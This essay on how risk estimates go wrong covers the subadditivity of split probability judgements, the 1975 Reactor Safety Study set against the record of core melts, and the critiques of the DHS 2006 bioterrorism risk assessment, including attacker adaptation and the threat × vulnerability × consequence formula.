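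In *Probability Judgment in Medicine* (Redelmeier, Koehler and colleagues, 1995), 52 physicians in Tel Aviv each read about a 67-year-old man with a heart attack and judged the probability of one of four outcomes. On average they gave him a 14% chance of dying in hospital, 26% of leaving hospital but dying within a year, 55% of living between one and ten years, and 69% of living longer. Exactly one of these must happen, yet the probabilities add up to 164%. The excess disappeared when there were only two outcomes. Medical students gave the same patient a 78% chance of surviving his stay in hospital and a 21% chance of dying there. So people underrate the alternatives that a question leaves vague, rather than overrating whatever they have to judge.

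This also explains the results with short fault trees, because "all other problems" is a vague alternative too. In another of the medical experiments, 59 physicians at Stanford assessed a woman with abdominal pain. Those who saw two named diagnoses gave "none of the above" a probability of 50%. Those who saw the same two plus three more gave the three additional diagnoses and "none of the above" a combined 69%. They gave gastroenteritis, which was on both lists, 16%, compared with 31% in the first group.

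Listing causes separately can make an estimate more accurate. In the US death statistics that Slovic and colleagues reproduce, disease accounts for about 92% of deaths from disease, accidents, suicide and homicide, so the 73% from adding up the parts is closer to the truth than the 58% for natural causes as a whole. Splitting accidents into many types would probably make the estimate less accurate, since people already thought that accidents killed as many Americans as diseases did, when diseases killed about 15 times as many.

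Naming an untypical example of an event can also lower people's estimates of its probability. Hadjichristidis, Sloman and Wisniewski (2001), in *Judging the Probability of Representative and Unrepresentative Unpackings*, gave 162 students short descriptions, such as one of a cheerful eight-year-old who loves stuffed animals, and asked how likely it was that she hated some types of pets. Across all the descriptions, the average answer was 56% without an example, 57% with a typical one ("tarantulas or some other types of pets") and 45% with an untypical one ("horses"). Sloman, Rottenstreich and colleagues (2004), in *Typical versus atypical unpacking and superadditive probability judgment*, found the same pattern and concluded that support theory in its existing form could not explain it.

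In these studies people made a single judgement about a category with an example attached, whereas people writing a risk register judge every row separately. The result therefore matters most for how they word a row. "Fraud, for example with forged parking permits" might get a lower probability than "fraud" alone. Separate judgements don't always add up to too much. *A note on superadditive probability judgment*, by Macchi, Osherson and Krantz, reports conditions in which they add up to less than 100%.

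### Splitting a job into tasks

Forecasts of working time are a useful comparison because they can eventually be checked against the actual time. In *Top-Down and Bottom-Up Expert Estimation of Software Development Effort*, Jørgensen had seven teams at a software company estimate two of its real projects, which took 1,340 and 766 hours. Each team estimated one project as a whole and the other by adding up its activities. Adding up activities reduced the average error from 45% to 23% on the larger project and from 55% to 31% on the smaller one.

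Listing activities did not raise the totals. On the larger project, the lists averaged 1,406 hours and the whole-project estimates 1,413. On the smaller one, the averages were 999 and 1,191. (The paper gives the latter as 1,091, which doesn't match the four teams' estimates.) The lists did reduce the scatter. For the larger project, whole-project estimates ranged from 540 to 2,200 hours, and list totals from 1,054 to 1,920.

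Seven teams are too few to settle much, and those adding up activities had 90 minutes to discuss their estimates instead of 60. They also used the breakdown the company used for most of its projects, so they were unlikely to forget a major activity. Few registers of new hazards can start from such a well-tested list. Jørgensen concludes that whole-project estimates were accurate only when somebody on the team remembered a very similar project. Jørgensen also cites two earlier studies. One found that lists made professionals more over-optimistic, and the other found a benefit in one experiment but not in a second.

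Lists didn't reduce overconfidence. Jørgensen's teams gave a minimum and a maximum for each project and were on average 86% sure that the true value lay between them, but it did in only 43% of cases, with either method. Connolly and Dean, in *Decomposed versus holistic estimates of effort required for software writing tasks*, asked programming students for full probability distributions of their own working times. Almost half of the actual times fell in the top or bottom 1% of these distributions, where about 2% should have, and splitting the work into subtasks didn't help.

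In a 2004 study by Kruger and Evans, people expected their Christmas shopping to take more days if they first listed everyone they were buying for. This suggested that listing the parts of a task could help correct the "planning fallacy", people's tendency to expect to finish sooner than they do. Hadjichristidis, Summers and Thomas, in *Unpacking Estimates of Task Duration*, showed that the effect depends on which parts are mentioned. They asked 152 students how long it would take to format a dictionary entry. Mentioning the quick steps, italics and bold type, made the estimates significantly lower than mentioning no steps. Mentioning the slow step, inserting phonetic characters, gave the highest estimates. Huang (2021) tested a split to-do list on online workers and found no reduction in the planning fallacy.

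### Both errors in one register

Suppose a bank's software has 20 serious failures a year. The bank's register names the causes of 12 of them, and nobody has thought of the causes of the other 8. Staff estimate each row separately and, as with the split branches of the fault tree, overestimate the named causes by 30%, which gives 15.6 failures. They also add an "other" row, but it allows for only 2 of the 8 remaining failures. The register's total is therefore 17.6, only 12% below the true number.

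The total looks good because two errors happen to offset each other. The register attributes 89% of failures to the named causes, which actually produce 60%, so the bank will spend too much on those and too little on finding new ones. If a consultant then splits every row in two without learning anything new about the software, and this raises the named part by another 30%, the total goes from too low to too high, at about 22.3.

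More generally, let *m* be the share of the true risk that the named rows miss, *k* the fraction of that share that the "other" row recovers, and *u* the overestimate on the named rows. The register's total, as a fraction of the true risk, is (1 − *m*)(1 + *u*) + *mk*. The errors cancel when *u* = *m*(1 − *k*) / (1 − *m*). For the bank, that is 0.4 × 0.75 / 0.6, or 50%. If the named rows covered only a tenth of the true risk and *k* were the same, *u* would have to be 675%. The overestimates in the experiments above were much smaller, at 26% for natural deaths, 30% for the split branches and 64% for the heart patient. A register that misses most of the risk will therefore usually be too low, however finely its rows are split.

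Rows for very rare events may be an exception. The death statistics in *Facts vs. Fears* include 13 causes that each killed fewer than 250 Americans a year, such as botulism, tornadoes and floods. Together they killed about 640 people a year, while participants' estimates add up to about 2,800. Someone who lists many remote hazards and guesses a frequency for each could easily get a total several times too high. Participants underestimated common causes, such as strokes, which killed about 209,000 people a year compared with their estimate of 7,100.

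### Testing the remedies

The most common remedy for missing rows is an "other" line. Every tree in the car experiment had one, along with a warning that the named causes were probably incomplete, and people still gave it far too small a share. Redelmeier and colleagues recommend breaking up broad categories and comparing possibilities at a similar level of detail, which works for causes that somebody can name. To estimate the rest, a company could check what share of last year's incidents fitted no row of the register it had written beforehand. If 30% didn't fit, "other" should start at about 30% of the new total. This assumes that next year's surprises will be about as frequent and costly as last year's, which is a poor assumption if the main worry is a rare disaster.

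Another remedy is to have people judge the total before they see the register, then compare it with the sum of the rows. The order matters because an incomplete list lowered people's judgement of the whole. Seeing any number first can also pull later estimates towards it. Slovic and colleagues describe two groups who estimated deaths from various causes, one after learning that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 people a year and the other after learning that electrocution killed 1,000. Both figures were accurate, but the groups' estimates differed by up to a factor of 5.

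Estimating the total separately avoids the excess from splitting, but the result isn't always more accurate than the sum. It was less accurate for natural deaths, and direct estimates of large, unfamiliar quantities did badly in the experiments on multiplying factors. If the two numbers differ greatly, at least one of them is wrong, so it makes sense to look for missing or inflated rows. Scaling the rows down to match the total is harder to justify. It makes sense for the heart patient, who can have only one of the four outcomes, but if someone has underestimated a register's total, scaling would shrink the rows to fit that error.

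The best-supported remedy is to replace judgements with frequencies from records. Merely asking people for a frequency helps a little, since Tversky and Koehler found less subadditivity in judgements of frequency than of probability. But memory and news coverage are poor substitutes for records. *Subadditivity in Memory for Personal Events* also found subadditivity when people estimated how often things had happened to them. In two US newspapers that Slovic and colleagues discuss, homicides got about three times as many articles as deaths from disease, although disease killed almost 100 times as many people. People's estimates of deaths followed the coverage closely, even after the researchers controlled for the true numbers.

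Records of past incidents provide no data on a cause that has never occurred, but the overall failure rate can still show that a list of causes is incomplete. Slovic and colleagues note that about 1 in 300 new dams fails when its reservoir is first filled, which includes failures from causes the engineers never thought of. If an itemised analysis of a new dam puts the chance of such a failure at 1 in 30,000, its engineers need a good reason to believe it is a hundred times safer than other new dams.

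## Nuclear reactors: the 1975 Reactor Safety Study and the accident record

Nuclear power allows the same comparison as the dam, but with a far more detailed analysis. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400 and led by Norman Rasmussen of MIT, estimated the chance of a reactor's core melting at about 1 in 20,000 per year. Cores have since melted about three to five times as often. This is a fairly small error for a number that the NRC declared unreliable in 1979, but some of the study's other estimates are much harder to defend.

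The first official estimate was a direct one. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, the Atomic Energy Commission, NRC's predecessor, relied on a poll of experts in 1957 to estimate the probability of an accident that might kill 3,400 people. In this accident, a reactor would lose its coolant, and both the emergency cooling and the containment building would fail. The commission put the probability at around 1 in a million per reactor-year (one reactor running for one year), but admitted that nobody knew the real figure.

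### From pumps and valves to a melted core

A core stays hot after the chain reaction stops, because radioactive material in the fuel keeps decaying. If cooling fails for long enough, the fuel melts. Rasmussen's team had no such accidents to count, because US commercial reactors of the type they studied had run for only about 200 reactor-years and none had melted any fuel. Sixty people spent three years and about four million dollars estimating how often fuel would melt, working from smaller failures. They modelled two plants in detail, a pressurised-water reactor and a boiling-water reactor, which were the main US designs.

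An event tree starts with a failure, such as a broken pipe, and branches at each safety system, which either works or fails. After the pipe breaks, the outcome might depend on electric power, emergency cooling, the removal of radioactive material from the air and the containment building. Four systems with two outcomes each make 16 sequences. Without electric power none of the other systems can run, so removing the impossible branches after a power failure cuts the number by about half. For the pressurised-water reactor, the full trees contained about 130,000 potential sequences, but a handful produced most of the risk.

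Each branch needed a probability, which usually came from a fault tree. The experiments on listing causes used a fault tree for a car that won't start, but the engineering version also has rules for combining probabilities. Safety systems need both alternating and direct current, so losing either disables them. If each has a 0.001 chance of failing, the chance of losing at least one is about 0.001 + 0.001 = 0.002. Alternating current fails only if the outside grid and the plant's own diesel generators both fail, so their probabilities are multiplied. The team extended the tree down to failures with usable data, such as a stuck valve or a maintenance error.

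One sequence for the pressurised-water reactor shows how the pieces fit together:

- The plant loses power from the grid, which happens about 0.2 times a year.
- The backup system that supplies cooling water then fails, with a probability of 1.5 × 10⁻⁴.
- Nobody restores grid power within about an hour, with a probability of 0.2.

The product is 0.2 × 1.5 × 10⁻⁴ × 0.2 = 6 × 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year, or one core melt in about 170,000 reactor-years.

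The middle number, the probability that the backup system fails, depends on the first event, the loss of grid power. With grid power available, that probability is 4 × 10⁻⁵. Without it, the system fails almost four times as often, largely because its electric pumps then need the diesel generators, one of which the plant shared with a neighbouring reactor. Using the probability with grid power would have given 1.6 × 10⁻⁶ for the sequence. The team called failures with a shared cause "common mode failures" and regarded finding them as the central task of the study.

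The team added up the sequences and got 6 × 10⁻⁵ core melts per reactor-year for the pressurised-water reactor and 3 × 10⁻⁵ for the boiling-water reactor. It rounded the average to 5 × 10⁻⁵, with an upper bound of 3 × 10⁻⁴, or about 1 in 3,300. For the 100 reactors that the US expected to have by 1980, the central estimate meant a 1 in 200 chance of a core melt each year.

Most component failure rates were uncertain by a factor of 3 or 10 either way, so the team gave each one a lognormal distribution and used Monte Carlo simulation to find the range for whole systems. They also compared the final estimate with the record of commercial and military reactors, which had run for almost 2,000 reactor-years without an accident that affected the public. That record suggested a rate below 1 in 1,000 per reactor-year, but it is a weak check, because even if the true rate had been 5 × 10⁻⁴, ten times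 the central estimate, there would have been a 37% chance of no accident in 2,000 reactor-years.

### Rough estimates inside the detailed model

Some of the inputs were rough estimates. An earthquake generally had to disable two safety systems to melt a core, and a fairly strong earthquake had a 0.001 chance of disabling each. The chance of disabling both was 10⁻⁶ if the failures were independent and 10⁻³ if they always happened together. The team had no data to choose between these values, so they took the geometric mean, about 3 × 10⁻⁵.

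The arithmetic mean would have been about 16 times higher, but the choice of mean hardly mattered, provided that the 0.001 was about right. For reactors on firm ground, where most US reactors stood, the team estimated that even complete dependence would give only 3 × 10⁻⁷ core melts per reactor-year from earthquakes of all sizes, less than 1% of the total.

Fires were a more serious problem. The team had judged, without a calculation, that fires added little to the risk. In March 1975, seven months before the final report, a worker looking for air leaks with a candle set fire to cables at the Browns Ferry plant in Alabama. The team then estimated that fires like this one would cause about 1 × 10⁻⁵ core melts per reactor-year, a fifth as many as all the other causes together. They concluded that their original judgement still held because the addition was within the uncertainty of their other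 estimates. That is true of the total risk, but the fire had revealed that their list of causes was missing one of the larger ones.

### The Lewis review

In its press release, NRC called the study realistic and repeated the study's most reassuring comparisons, such as a 1 in 5 billion yearly chance that someone living near a reactor would die in an accident there. Congressman Morris Udall had misgivings, especially about the executive summary, and NRC appointed seven reviewers under the physicist Harold Lewis. In *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission*, Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) praised the method and recommended that NRC use it more widely. They could not tell whether the accident probabilities were too high or too low, but were sure that the error bounds were "greatly understated".

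They gave several reasons. Many failure rates rested on too little data, some of the statistical methods were wrong, and the team had no good way to quantify failures with a common cause. They were also unconvinced that fires, earthquakes and accidents started by people contributed as little to the risk as the study claimed. Other errors probably made the risk look too high. Many inputs reflected regulators' habit of choosing cautious values, and the model did not account for operators improvising, as they had at Browns Ferry.

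They also found the report so hard to follow that outsiders could barely check it. A model with thousands of inputs is little better than a guess if nobody can trace how the inputs produce the answer.

On 18 January 1979, the NRC accepted these findings. In the policy statement that its chairman, Hendrie (1979), sent to Congress, the commission withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and said it did not regard the estimate of overall risk as reliable. It still supported wider use of probabilistic risk assessment, and it allowed staff who took account of the criticisms to use the study's estimates to compare designs or requirements.

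The electricity industry's reply, Science Applications, Inc.'s *Comparison of the EPRI and Lewis Committee Review of the Reactor Safety Study*, drew on reviews from the Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI), the industry's research body. It concluded that the study's mean was most likely 12 times too high and could be at most 4 times too low. It also conceded that the error bars were too small by a factor of 13. *WASH-1400* (1981), an article in the journal *Nuclear Technology*, cites an EPRI report for the view that the error bounds were perhaps understated but not necessarily by much, which is hard to reconcile with a factor of 13. Science Applications was also not neutral, since it had helped Rasmussen's team quantify the fault trees and event trees.

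### Three Mile Island

Lewis and colleagues had complained that neither NRC's research nor its regulation adequately reflected one of the study's main results. Rasmussen's team had found that much of the risk came from small leaks, human error and "transients", which are events that force a reactor to shut down. In the pressurised-water reactor, the smallest class of pipe break accounted for about 2 × 10⁻⁵ core melts per reactor-year and the largest for only 3 × 10⁻⁶.

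On 28 March 1979, ten weeks after the NRC's statement, the main pumps supplying water to the steam generators stopped at unit 2 of Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. This was a transient, and the reactor shut down as designed. A relief valve then stuck open and let coolant escape, much as a small pipe break would. The operators mistakenly thought the reactor had too much water and cut back the emergency cooling, and about half the core melted.

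The accident combined all three neglected kinds of failure. Its consequences also fitted the study's estimate that the most likely core melt would kill nobody, because the containment would keep most of the radioactivity in. NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011), a short history of the project, says the accident rescued the study.

The study's estimate of core-melt frequency looked less accurate. US commercial reactors had run for perhaps 450 reactor-years by then. At the central estimate of 5 × 10⁻⁵ per reactor-year, the chance of a core melt in that time was about 2%, and at the upper bound it was about 13%. One accident can't show which rate was right, but it favours the reviewers' view that the range was too narrow over the claim in an industry analysis that the central estimate was much too high.

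The NRC later searched 19,400 reports from 1969 to 1979 for near misses. According to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Risk Studies*, it found 169 possible precursors of severe core damage, 52 of them significant. Three Mile Island ranked as the most serious, followed by the Browns Ferry fire. Near misses give regulators far more data than meltdowns alone, but analysts still have to estimate how close each one came to severe core damage.

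### Dividing accidents by reactor-years

The operating record now allows a much simpler estimate. Since the mid-1980s, about 420 power reactors have been running worldwide in a typical year, for a total of about 17,000 reactor-years. Earlier operation adds around 4,000, bringing the total to roughly 20,000. In that time, accidents have destroyed or badly melted five cores: one at Three Mile Island, one at Chernobyl in 1986 and three at Fukushima Daiichi in 2011. Five divided by 20,000 is 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, or 1 in 4,000 per reactor-year.

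The result depends on what counts as an accident and which reactors belong in the comparison:

| What is counted | Accidents | Approximate reactor-years | Rate per reactor-year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Badly damaged cores, all designs | 5 | 20,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
| Separate events, all designs | 3 | 20,000 | 1 in 6,700 |
| Badly damaged cores, water-cooled designs like those in the study | 4 | 16,000 | 1 in 4,000 |
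| Separate events, the same designs | 2 | 16,000 | 1 in 8,000 |
| The same designs, US only | 1 | 5,000 | 1 in 5,000 |
| Badly damaged cores plus four smaller fuel melts, all designs | 9 | 20,000 | 1 in 2,200 |

The third, fourth and fifth rows exclude Chernobyl because it had a very different, graphite-moderated design. The four smaller melts in the last row happened at Fermi 1 in Michigan, Lucens in Switzerland and Saint-Laurent in France, which had two. Together, these choices change the result by a factor of less than four.

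The accident rate depends on how Fukushima is counted. *The unsustainable legacy of the Nuclear Age* (2018) lists four accidents there, for a total of six severe accidents since 1979, or about one every seven years. The fourth is presumably unit 4, which suffered an explosion but had no fuel in its core. Counting Fukushima as one accident would give three in 39 years, or one every 13 years.

All three cores that melted at Fukushima should count in an estimate of how many cores will melt. But the same tsunami caused all three meltdowns, so they are not independent evidence of how often accidents happen. With Fukushima counted as one of three events, the 90% range for the accident rate is about 1 in 24,000 to 1 in 2,600.

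The study's estimate of 1 in 20,000 is just inside that range. If it were right, the average would be one accident in 20,000 reactor-years, with about an 8% chance of three or more. The observed rates, 1 in 4,000 for melted cores and 1 in 6,700 for accidents, are inside the study's own range, which went up to 1 in 3,300. If the study's core-melt frequency had been 12 times too high, as the industry's figure for the mean might suggest, we would expect fewer than 0.1 melted cores by now, but five have melted.

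This comparison is a little unfair to Rasmussen's team, who modelled two US plants and warned against applying their result to future reactors. The simple estimate is too broad, because it treats reactors from 1970 and 2020 as equally dangerous. Operators and regulators made many changes after each accident, so the rate today may be lower, but we can't yet confirm this from the record. Reactors have run for about 6,500 reactor-years since Fukushima without another such accident. Even at the old rate of one per 6,700 reactor-years, there would be about a 38% chance of seeing none in that time.

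A total can also be roughly correct when its parts are wrong. At Fukushima, an earthquake cut off the grid and the tsunami flooded the emergency generators. This resembles the power-loss sequence in the study, except that one cause knocked out both supplies and kept workers from restoring power for days. The study's 0.2 probability of failing to restore power within an hour was based on ordinary outages, and the team expected floods and tidal waves to add little to the risk at US plants.

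Estimates of the largest accidents are harder to test. *Exploring the limits of safety analysis in complex technological systems* (2012) compares a curve from nuclear risk assessments with the losses from 99 events at nuclear facilities between 1952 and 2009. On that curve, frequency falls quickly as losses grow. The recorded losses follow a power law, which falls much more slowly, so very large losses are more common than the assessments imply. The events come from several kinds of nuclear facility, so they are weaker evidence about power reactors alone.

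### The chance that the model is wrong

Rasmussen's team gave a probability of about 1 in a billion per reactor-year for the worst accident it considered, which would kill 3,300 people. No operating record could have confirmed such a number. *Probing the Improbable* (Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg, 2008) explains why calculations like this deserve suspicion even when nobody can find a mistake in them. An expert's calculated probability assumes that the argument behind it is sound, but the theory might be wrong, the model might leave something out, or somebody might have made an arithmetical error.

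If X is the accident and A means that the argument is sound, the full probability is

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose a model reports a risk of 1 in a million. There is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the model is unsound, and if it is, the risk is 1 in 100. Then

P(X) = 0.000001 × 0.999 + 0.01 × 0.001 ≈ 0.000011,

or about 11 in a million. Over 90% of the risk comes from the possibility that the model is wrong. Improving the model's answer from 1 in a million to 1 in a billion would only reduce the total from 11 to 10 in a million.

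Mistakes can make a risk look too high as well as too low. But if the reported risk is 1 in a million, correcting an overestimate can lower it by at most 1 in a million, while correcting an underestimate can raise it by much more. Monte Carlo simulation doesn't solve this problem, because it varies only the model's inputs, not its structure.

The 1 in 100 is the weak point of the argument, because nobody can calculate the risk when the calculation itself is wrong. The number has to come from a rough estimate or from experience. If it were 1 in 100,000, the correction would add only 1% to the original estimate, so the possibility of error doesn't make every tiny risk large. But to justify a tiny estimate, analysts need some reason besides the model to think the risk is low.

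For core melts, the record provided such a reason. If someone in 1975 had given the study a 10% chance of being unsound, and had used the 1 in 1,000 limit from experience for that case, the estimate would have roughly tripled, from 5 × 10⁻⁵ to about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴. For the accident with 3,300 deaths, even a 1% chance that the model was unsound, with a true risk of 1 in a million in that case, would have multiplied the estimate by 11. Hendrie's letters similarly required NRC staff to note how hard it is to be confident in estimates far below the limits set by experience.

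### What the detail was good for

The study was most useful for finding weak points. In the pressurised-water reactor, two valves in a row separated the high-pressure cooling system from pipes designed for about a quarter of the pressure. Operators could not tell if one valve had failed open, and if the second then broke, coolant and radioactivity would escape outside the containment building. The team estimated the frequency of this accident at 4 × 10⁻⁶ per reactor-year, which made it the largest source of severe releases from that reactor. They calculated that testing the valves monthly would make it about 20 times less likely.

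That advice holds even if the 4 × 10⁻⁶ is wrong by a factor of ten. A mistake that affects all the sequences equally can make a model's total badly wrong but leaves their order unchanged, so comparisons between them can still be right. But those comparisons can't include a sequence that nobody has listed. The NRC history similarly notes that fault trees were good at exposing unexpected weaknesses, but that the odds they produced were realistic only with enough data and imagination.

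Counting accidents and doing three divisions now gives a better estimate of the total than the 1975 model did. But no one would have learned from that calculation that those valves needed testing, and it became possible only after the accidents had happened.

Modellers of AI-assisted cyberattacks have since followed the study's example, but they have much less data. Reactors use pumps, pipes and valves that are also found in chemical plants and coal-fired power stations, so Rasmussen's team could borrow failure rates from decades of industrial use. They could also check their predictions for two reactor systems with enough operating data, where the predicted failure rates were within about a factor of 2 of the observed ones. An AI model has no comparable parts with known failure rates. Its developer may also replace it within months, whereas a reactor keeps much the same design for decades.

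Physics also limits how a reactor can cause a large release. The fuel must melt, which happens only if it produces more heat than the cooling system removes, so engineers can work backwards from a short list of conditions. Nobody has a similar list for how people might misuse an AI system. Rasmussen's team left sabotage out of the study's total because they found no convincing way to estimate how often anyone would try it.

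## The US government's bioterrorism risk assessment of 2006

Rasmussen's team left sabotage out of its total, but three decades later the US Department of Homeland Security (DHS) used the same kind of analysis on a purely deliberate threat. Its Bioterrorism Risk Assessment of 2006 ranked 28 biological agents by the deaths expected from terrorists using them. In 2008 a scientific committee advised against basing decisions on the ranking, mainly because the model treated terrorists' choices as random events, like pump failures. Bioterrorist attacks are too rare for anyone to check the ranking against outcomes, so the dispute has been about the method.

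A White House directive of 2004 required DHS to produce a bioterrorism risk assessment every two years. *Scientists Urge DHS to Improve Bioterrorism Risk Assessment* (Parnell, Borio and colleagues, 2008) says the assessment was intended for finding where the country was vulnerable and deciding which countermeasures to fund first. All five authors had served on the committee.

### Seventeen stages

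The most detailed public account of the model is *Description and Analysis of the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk*, a chapter of *A Call for Change* (2008). DHS had requested this review from the National Academies' National Research Council. The model was an event tree, as in the reactor study, with 17 stages from the decision to attack to the detection of the attack. At five stages, the authorities might detect or stop the attack. The other 12 represented the attackers' choices, such as the type of target (eight options) and the agent (28 options).

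In theory the tree had about a billion paths, but many ended early, for example when the authorities caught the group. The largest tree for a single agent therefore had 192,928 scenarios, and one of the smaller trees had 1,184. A full tree for one agent still needed at least 5,448 different probabilities. Unlike Rasmussen's team, DHS had to get most of its numbers from expert elicitation. The committee understood that most of the experts worked for Battelle Memorial Institute, the contractor that built the model. DHS has said that intelligence analysts supplied the probabilities of terrorists' choices.

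The experts gave an expected value for each probability, usually with some indication of its range. A Monte Carlo simulation then drew 500 complete sets of probabilities for each agent. For each set, the program multiplied together the probabilities along every path and the deaths at its end, then added up the results. A typical scenario might have a probability of 1 in 10 billion and kill tens of thousands of people. DHS then divided each agent's risk by the total for all 28, so that the average risks added up to 1.

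### The committee's verdict

*Improving the Department of Homeland Security's Biological Threat Risk Assessment*, another chapter of the National Academies' review, concluded that the assessment "should not be used as a basis for decision making" until DHS corrected its flaws. The committee thought the rankings were probably biased, by an amount nobody could determine.

The committee's main objection was that the probabilities of terrorists' choices did not depend on what those choices would achieve. If scientists discovered that an agent was far more dangerous than previously thought, its death toll in the model would rise, but the probability of terrorists choosing it would stay the same. The committee wanted the probabilities to be calculated from a model of the attackers' goals and options instead of taken from experts' guesses. The guesses also mattered a lot for the ranking, since three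 of the 28 agents together had an 80% chance of being chosen.

Parnell and colleagues illustrate the objection with the attacks of 11 September 2001. Experts would have thought it unlikely that terrorists would choose the World Trade Center as a target or planes as weapons, and multiplying these low probabilities by the number of deaths would have made the risk look insignificant. This example is less convincing than the committee's main argument, because any particular plot is unlikely beforehand. Low probabilities are a mistake only if they are lower than they should be, and a list of thousands of unlikely plots can still give a realistic estimate of the total risk.

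The committee also recommended making the model much simpler by merging stages and removing two of them, the frequency of attacks and the potential for repeated attacks. The stage for repeated attacks contained a mathematical error. If each further attack succeeds with probability λ and the series ends at the first failure, the expected number of successful attacks is 1 / (1 − λ), which is 10 for λ = 0.9. The assessment's formula gave 1.25, and the contractor's attempted correction gave 91.

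The committee said the 500 random draws were also unnecessary, because expected deaths depend only on the average of each probability. Suppose two steps must both succeed, and experts think each is equally likely to have a 10% or a 30% chance. Each average is 20%, so the chance that both succeed is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%, without any simulation. This shortcut requires the errors at different stages to be independent. If the chances are either both 10% or both 30%, the answer is 5%, and the difference can grow with more stages.

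Dividing every result by the total also hid the overall level of risk. The committee imagined new detectors and quarantine rules that cut deaths from every agent to a third of their previous level. None of the published results would change, because each agent's share of the total would stay the same. Such a ranking might help DHS choose between two vaccines, but it can't show whether biodefence deserves more money than, say, flood protection.

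### The department's reply

DHS (2008) rejected most of this in a technical review of a draft. It said the intelligence analysts had already taken terrorists' aims and abilities into account when they gave their probabilities. It also objected to the committee's alternatives, which assume that attackers choose whatever does the most damage. It argued that even the US government, after years of modelling, could not always predict the consequences of a biological attack, so terrorists would hardly know which option was worst. A realistic model would need the consequences that terrorists expect, and DHS had no data on those.

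In part of its reply, DHS questioned the quality of the review. The committee had criticised the disease-spread models as too complex for the available data, but DHS said the committee had examined plans for the 2008 version. The 2006 assessment used models of that type for only 6 of the 28 agents. DHS admitted one mathematical mistake but said it had not affected the results, and said it could undo the division by the total at the "push of a button". It also pointed out that the same committee had called the method "adequate but incomplete" in an interim report.

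DHS had also run a simpler analysis alongside the event tree, scoring the agents on several criteria. It confirmed 75–80% of the priorities, which gives some reassurance about the ranking, although both analyses may have relied on the same judgements. The result also supports the committee's case for simplicity, because DHS could apparently have found most of its priorities without estimating thousands of probabilities.

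DHS promised in its *Comments Relative to the National Research Council Report* to adopt the recommendations it considered credible and substantiated. The 2008 assessment included several changes, but Parnell and colleagues wrote that none would have altered the committee's findings. GAO, Congress's audit office, reported in *Chemical, Biological, Radiological, and Nuclear Risk Assessments* (2012) that DHS had spent at least $70 million on more than 20 such assessments since 2004. GAO found that they had directly informed only 2 of 12 plans for responding to attacks and indirectly informed another 7.

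### Attackers who change targets

DHS also asked two risk analysts, Barry Ezell and Detlof von Winterfeldt, to poll other specialists. DHS lists John Garrick, who co-wrote the 1981 definition of risk, among those polled. DHS concluded from the poll and a literature review that assigning probabilities to terrorists' decisions was at best reasonable and at worst a matter of scientific debate.

Ezell, von Winterfeldt and colleagues, including the manager of the DHS assessment, published a longer defence in 2010. Brown and Cox (2011), in *How Probabilistic Risk Assessment Can Mislead Terrorism Risk Analysts*, quote its central claim that all probabilities depend on the analyst's current knowledge, so those for terrorism are not fundamentally different from those for natural hazards or machines. The claim has some merit, because an analyst who doesn't know which target a group will choose can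 express that uncertainty as a probability, even if the group has already decided. But using that probability to choose defensive measures is a problem, because the measures can change it.

Suppose there is a 10% chance of an attack each year, and experts think it would hit target A with a probability of 80% and target B with 20%. An attack on an unprotected target does $100 million of damage. For $5 million a year, the government can protect only A, which reduces the damage from an attack there to $10 million, or protect both targets, which reduces the damage from an attack on either one to $40 million. The table gives the expected loss in millions of dollars a year, excluding the cost of the defence.

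| Defence | Attackers ignore the defence | Half the attacks on A move to B | All the attacks on A move to B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| A only | 2.8 | 6.4 | 10 |
| Both, less well | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A list with fixed probabilities contains only the first column of losses, so it favours protecting A. That would save $7.2 million a year for $5 million. But if more than about 17% of the attacks on A move to B, protecting both is better, and if more than about 31% move, protecting A costs more than it saves. If they all move, the government gets nothing for its money. (Some attackers might give up instead, which would make protecting A look better than it does here.)

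Ezell and colleagues could answer that experts can give separate probabilities for each possible defence, such as the chance of an attack on B if the government protects A. That is feasible with two targets and three options, but with 28 agents and many combinations of defences, it would take far more judgements than even the 2006 assessment used.

One of the committee's alternatives avoids the judgements by assuming that attackers see the defence the government has chosen and pick the most damaging attack. The government then limits the damage with whatever it has prepared. In the example, this method would protect both targets, which would reduce the damage from the worst attack from $100 million to $40 million. The committee accepted that the approach is conservative. DHS's objection still has merit because real attackers probably know less than the method assumes, though more than a fixed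 list allows for.

Attackers can also change their plans after learning something new. In an example by Brown and Cox, attack A has a 30% chance of success and attack B has 60%, and a successful attack kills a million people unless there is a defence. An analyst might conclude that the attackers will choose B, but they may be able to find out beforehand whether B would work and switch to A if it wouldn't. In that case, concentrating the defence on B saves an expected 540,000 lives, while splitting it between the two saves 576,000. This example is weaker evidence against fixed probabilities than Brown and Cox suggest, because an analyst who knew about the attackers' research could put 60% on B and 40% on A, and would correctly decide to split the defence.

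### Threat times vulnerability times consequence

Ezell and colleagues also defended a formula that DHS used widely:

Risk = threat × vulnerability × consequence

Threat is the probability of an attack, vulnerability is the probability that it succeeds if it happens, and consequence is the damage if it succeeds. Tony Cox, who co-wrote the 2011 paper, had already criticised the formula in *Some Limitations of “Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence”* (Cox 2008). Brown and Cox summarise the objections: the formula ignores correlations between the three factors, its terms are poorly defined, and it doesn't show what a defence would achieve for its cost or how to divide money among several targets.

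Their own counterexample uses made-up records of 2,111 past attacks, some by elite attackers and some by ordinary ones. The table shows how many succeeded.

| Attackers | Type A attacks | Type B attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Elite | 500 of 1,000 (50%) | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Ordinary | 5 of 100 (5%) | 100 of 1,000 (10%) |
| All | 505 of 1,100 (46%) | 110 of 1,011 (11%) |

Both groups of attackers succeed about twice as often with type B as with type A. But if the consequences are equal, a defender who sees only the bottom row would rate type A as almost five times as risky. The defender would estimate the threat from type A at 1,100 / 2,111 = 52% and the vulnerability at 46%, and multiply them to get 0.24. The same calculation for type B gives 0.48 × 0.11 = 0.05. Type A has the higher overall success rate only because the elite attackers nearly always choose it. Statisticians call this reversal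 Simpson's paradox.

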